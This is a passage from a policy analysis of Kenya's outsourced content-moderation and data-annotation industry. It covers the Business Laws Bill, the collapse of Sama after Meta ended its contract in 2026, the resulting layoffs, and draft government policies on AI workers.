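The bill's supporters confirm part of this account. *Outrage over proposed law to gag tech workers* (Kihaki, 2024) reported that, according to Cheruiyot, the trade ministry had collected the proposals from "different industry players" as part of a programme to make Kenya more competitive. On X, he called the change the industry's "ask to us as a country". A factsheet published with the reforms also described the new liability rules as a response to companies that wanted to open call centres or other outsourcing businesses in Kenya.

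Cheruiyot did not name the companies that had asked. A Meta spokesperson told Perrigo that the company "has not advocated for changes to these laws". SOMO is highly critical of Meta but offers no direct evidence to the contrary. It suggests that Meta may not have needed to lobby, because the outsourcing companies had already made clear that the work could go elsewhere. That is plausible, but weaker than the claim that Meta wrote or requested the bill.

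Companies in every country ask for favourable laws, and a trade ministry can be expected to listen. The timing is harder to defend, because the government was proposing to change the rules on a question that workers had already taken to court. But Parliament has been less obedient than Mutemi's account implies. The Senate took almost nine months to pass the bill after its publication, and Kimani complained to the National Assembly about the delay. The law apparently still hasn't changed, two years after Ruto announced that it had.

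An earlier dispute over ride-hailing apps suggests how much such pressure can achieve. According to SOMO, Kenya's transport regulator proposed capping the apps' commission from drivers at 15 per cent, when Uber was taking 25 per cent and Bolt 20. The companies warned that the cap would deter investment and destroy tens of thousands of economic opportunities. In 2022 the government made a concession and raised the cap to 18 per cent, still well below Uber's rate. Drivers had gone on strike over their pay, but moderators have less bargaining power of that kind because the public rarely sees their work and many have signed confidentiality agreements.

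The case for the bill depends on jobs. Cheruiyot argues that outsourcing employs thousands of Kenyans and could employ millions, more than even Ruto has promised. Odanga Madung, a technology analyst in Nairobi, told Perrigo that Ruto was in effect presenting the lawsuits to young Kenyans as a threat to their future. Mutemi rejects the idea that Kenya must accept exploitation to get jobs.

Shielding clients might make some of them more willing to send work to Kenya. But they would still need outsourcing companies there to hire the workers, and clause 11 would increase those companies' legal risk. A commercial lawyer told TechCabal that the liability rules could curb exploitation but might also deter large outsourcing companies worried about the cost.

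## The end of Sama's Meta contract in 2026 and the government's new policies

The Business Laws Bill is meant to bring new clients to Kenya. In April 2026, while the bill was still before Parliament, Sama lost Meta, its client since 2017, when Meta ended a large contract. On 16 April, Sama notified 1,108 people in Nairobi that it intended to make them redundant. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported from a letter to creditors that by November the company was winding down and liquidating its assets.

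### The redundancies

Meta withdrew data annotation work from Sama. Some Kenyan reports of the layoffs also mention content moderation, but Sama had already stopped moderating for Meta, as an AP report on WHIO points out. Some of the annotation helped train the AI in Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which can answer questions about what the wearer is looking at. In late February two Swedish newspapers, *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, published accounts by unnamed Sama workers who had reviewed footage from the glasses, including footage of people undressing, having sex and using the toilet.

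Meta told the BBC, in a report that MyJoyOnline republished, that it had paused work with Sama while it looked into these claims. It then ended the contract, saying Sama "don't meet our standards". Sama replied that it had always met the required standards and that Meta had never notified it of any failure. When Sama announced the redundancies, its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, had given the blander explanation that "client programmes evolve", according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Sama had tried and failed to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi.

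Naftali Wambalo, a petitioner in the moderators' cases who belongs to the Africa Tech Workers Movement, had spoken to workers on the glasses contract. He thinks Meta wanted to stop them from revealing that people sometimes watch the footage, and told the BBC that Meta's standards were "standards of secrecy". Meta did not address the allegation. Its account connects the pause to the newspaper reports, so the publicity probably mattered, but that doesn't prove Meta was punishing anyone. It may have wanted to distance itself from a privacy scandal, or decided that Sama could not keep customers' footage confidential. Whatever Meta's motive, annotators elsewhere have seen more than a thousand people lose their jobs after a few people spoke to journalists.

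The Oversight Lab called the redundancies unlawful. Sama issued its notice on a Thursday and reportedly told staff to leave the premises by the following Wednesday, four working days later. The Lab called this "the clearest show of contempt for Kenyan laws", according to HapaKenya. TechTrendsKE's *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026) reports that Sama said it was following Section 40 of the Employment Act and called its announcement a notice of "intended redundancy".

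Section 40 requires at least a month's notice of an intended redundancy. If Sama ended people's employment on 22 April, the Lab's complaint is strong. If Sama sent them home but kept them employed and paid for the rest of the month, it may have complied. The Lab said it was advising the workers on their legal options, but no court appears to have ruled on the notice. Severance was still under discussion two months later, according to *Sama's 1,108 lost jobs an indication of how fragile our AI economy* (Otieno, 2026).

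Sama promised counselling and help with the transition. It is unclear what this amounted to, and the company's closure makes lasting support unlikely.

Regulators responded to the footage rather than the layoffs. The British data regulator wrote to Meta, and its Kenyan counterpart opened an investigation, which more than 150 organisations supported in a letter, according to HapaKenya (2026). The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* also mentions a class action. These actions may help the people the glasses filmed, but privacy law will not replace the wages of the annotators who were laid off.

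### "A house on sand"

The Lab responded to the layoffs by criticizing the government's plan more broadly. It said that taking part in the AI supply chain through outsourcing is "like building a house on sand" and "cannot lead to economic growth". Mutemi similarly told the BBC that the work was "a very flimsy foundation" for an industry that Kenyans had been told was their way into AI.

Sama's history supports the part about sand. Meta hired it in 2017 to label data, and about 1,500 people did the work. Sama later labelled data for other big companies too, but WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* explains that no other client was waiting to take on the staff when Meta left. Famous clients therefore give little security if one of them pays for most of the jobs. The 1,108 redundancies equal about 3 per cent of the industry's workforce, as counted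 by Invest Kenya. They followed a decision by one company in California, and the work was due to stop within the month.

Dependence on one client can also affect workers while the contract lasts. Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung after he tried to organise a union among its Facebook moderators in 2019. According to Vota, Sama wrote in his dismissal letter that he had put the company's relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Even if that is true, the letter suggests that managers were closely watching their main client's reaction. An outsourcing company that depends on one client has a strong reason to treat a labour dispute as a threat to everyone's job.

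The Lab says Meta and Sama have harmed nearly 2,000 Kenyan workers through arbitrary and unlawful actions. The two rounds of layoffs it mentions, over 250 moderators in 2023 and 1,108 people in 2026, total only about 1,360, so its count must include other workers. It also points to Remotasks, an online platform that closed Kenyan workers' accounts without notice and left many of them unpaid for completed work. Meta bought a large stake in the platform's parent company, Scale AI, in 2025. People who pick up tasks on a platform are even easier to drop than Sama's staff, who could at least invoke a redundancy law.

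In the same spring, ADEC Innovations, another outsourcing company, pledged an investment tied to 2,000 jobs, nearly twice as many as Sama was cutting. If created, those jobs would more than replace the number Kenya was losing at Sama. But the Sama workers already had rent to pay, and nothing guaranteed that ADEC would want the same people or skills.

The randomised trial in Nairobi is the best evidence that Sama's jobs helped people, but it does not resolve this worry. Vota points out that workers in the trial who left Sama did so one at a time, while the company was hiring. Nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with similar experience look for work in the same city in the same month. Many would presumably compete for the same few annotation jobs.

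The second half of the Lab's claim is too strong. Outsourced work has raised incomes in Nairobi, and India and the Philippines built large industries on it. In *How BPO sector can be a pillar of Kenya's next digital economy*, a November 2026 article for *The Standard*, John Paul Okwiri makes the optimistic case that the country's young, digitally skilled people can support a billion-dollar export industry. His figure is close to Invest Kenya's projection for 2030, and the supply of young workers is not in doubt. But an industry that size could still depend on a handful of foreign companies, and the Lab is worried about how quickly it could shrink.

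Otieno, in *The Star* in June, proposes a way to reduce the risk without giving up on the industry. An outsourcing company that earns more than 60 per cent of its income from one client would lose part of its tax break. The state would also buy data labelling and testing from Nairobi companies for its own systems, such as the judiciary's AI assistant and the national digital ID. The existing tax breaks give the government bargaining power.

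The 60 per cent rule would need careful drafting. A new outsourcing company often starts with a single client, and an established one could cross the threshold just because a smaller client left, which would raise its taxes when it could least afford them. A grace period would deal with both problems. State contracts would give companies some steady local income, though probably far less than a client like Meta provides. Labelling ID records would require much better privacy safeguards than the glasses work seems to have had. Even so, Otieno's proposal is more useful than another jobs target, because it would reward companies for making their existing jobs more secure.

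### Does holding clients to account drive them away?

Mutemi believes that Meta has made an example of Kenya. She told SOMO that its conduct sends the message "if you dare to hold us accountable, we will just move", and that other governments are now scared. Ruto's remark about Sama and Uganda also assumed that lawsuits can lead to job losses, but he concludes that Kenya should make itself easier to invest in, while Mutemi concludes that it should not give in to the threat.

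The end of moderation at Sama in 2023 is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Sama announced the decision in January, eight months after Motaung sued. It blamed the economic climate, and Meta said it respected Sama's decision, according to a *Financial Times* report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta then gave the work to Majorel, which also operated in Nairobi, so at first it changed contractors without leaving the country. Meta also kept about 1,500 Sama staff on data labelling. It could have withdrawn that work too if it had found being sued in Kenya intolerable.

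Moderation later moved to Ghana, according to a media investigation cited by SOMO. By then the labour court had ruled that Meta could be sued in Kenya, so the order of events fits Mutemi's account, and this is probably her best example. However, WeeTracker reports that in the two years before the Sama layoffs, Meta invested more in automated filtering and moved some contracts to cheaper providers. Meta might therefore have left Nairobi even if no moderator had gone to court.

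The 2026 cut fits the theory least well. Meta kept buying annotation from Sama for almost four years after the first lawsuit and for 19 months after losing in the Court of Appeal. It withdrew within two months of the stories about the glasses. Neither company mentioned the lawsuits or automation in explaining why the contract ended. If Wambalo is right, Meta left because workers had talked to the press, which is also a way of holding a company to account. But a law limiting lawsuits against clients would not have prevented those stories.

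Sama's closure gives the government a better argument, since the company itself cited lawsuits. Legal costs and the prospect of large damages could easily have deterred new clients or lenders. Yet Sama had been in court since 2022 and survived as long as it had Meta's work, and it was liquidating within seven months of losing that work. Sama's accounts would be needed to tell whether the lawsuits stopped it from recovering after it lost the contract, or whether losing the contract left it unable to bear the lawsuits.

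In either case, the Business Laws Bill would have been an odd way to save Sama, because it makes outsourcing companies responsible for their workers' claims. The closure also shows why Mutemi insists on being able to sue the client. A company in liquidation uses its assets to pay its creditors, so moderators who eventually win against Sama may find little left, while Meta, also a defendant, will still be able to pay. The labour court postponed another ruling in February 2026, delaying the trial further, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

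Ruto's side can fairly reply that many other clients may have read about the lawsuits and chosen another country without anyone noticing. Still, the known cases suggest that clients also leave over price, technology and bad publicity. Protecting clients from lawsuits would remove at most one of their reasons for leaving, and workers would lose their claim against the richest party.

### The outsourcing policy and the draft AI policy

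At the beginning of July 2026, the Cabinet adopted an outsourcing policy and set up a standing committee on AI, according to Whitehead's *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy* (2026). The outsourcing policy is presumably a version of the labour ministry's 2025 document. Cabinet approval commits ministries to a direction but does not by itself give workers a right they can enforce in court.

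The second policy, the ICT ministry's draft on AI and other emerging technologies, is more ambitious but less advanced. Its part on workers covers content moderators, data annotators and people who check the quality of AI systems' answers. Under the main proposals, described in ITWeb Africa's *Kenya sets standards for AI workers*, employers would have to protect workers from prolonged exposure to disturbing material and give them access to mental health services. Guidelines would cover written contracts, grievance procedures and minimum workplace standards, and any surveillance of workers would have to be proportionate.

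The government would compare Kenyan wages with international rates for the same work, and employers would have to disclose their pay structures. That would help workers and unions bargain, since they rarely know what others earn. But the comparison would not set a minimum wage, and its effect would depend largely on which countries the government chose. Kenyan wages would look low at almost every employer if compared with those in the United States, but a comparison with other low-cost outsourcing countries might justify current pay.

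The draft policy would also apply to foreign companies that use outsourcing companies in Kenya, making them accountable for the work they commission. This provision comes closest to Mutemi's central demand, but it is hard to reconcile with the Business Laws Bill. If the bill became law and the policy did not, a court would apply the bill.

ITWeb Africa links the draft to years of complaints from workers, not to the Sama layoffs. The ministry took comments until 4 August. The policy still appears to be a draft in early December, so its requirements on duty of care, pay disclosure and accountability for clients are not yet binding.

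The draft would meet only some of Mutemi's demands, even if the government adopted it unchanged. Its mental health duties would answer her call for proper care, and written contracts could make recruitment more honest if they had to describe the actual work. But the reported proposals don't offer compensation to people who have already become ill, or promise the investigations into companies' treatment of workers that The Oversight Lab wants. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that in November more than 100 former workers were still seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative.

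Parliament has shown little support for strict rules on AI. In October a Senate committee rejected the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026, which would have created a commissioner with powers to audit AI systems and investigate complaints. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the committee found the fines, prison terms and compliance duties too heavy for a young sector. Its concern for small Kenyan start-ups was reasonable, but Meta and OpenAI can afford compliance costs that a start-up cannot. A law on outsourced data work could exempt small local companies and still bind large foreign clients.

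The Business Laws Bill may be the quickest way to give the draft protections legal force, since the National Assembly's finance committee already plans to amend it. MPs could add the mental health duties and state that clients remain liable. They could also require a client to give several months' notice before ending a large contract, or to pay the workers' wages for that period. The reported proposals in the draft AI policy include no such requirement, although a few months' notice is the protection Sama's annotators most obviously lacked in April.
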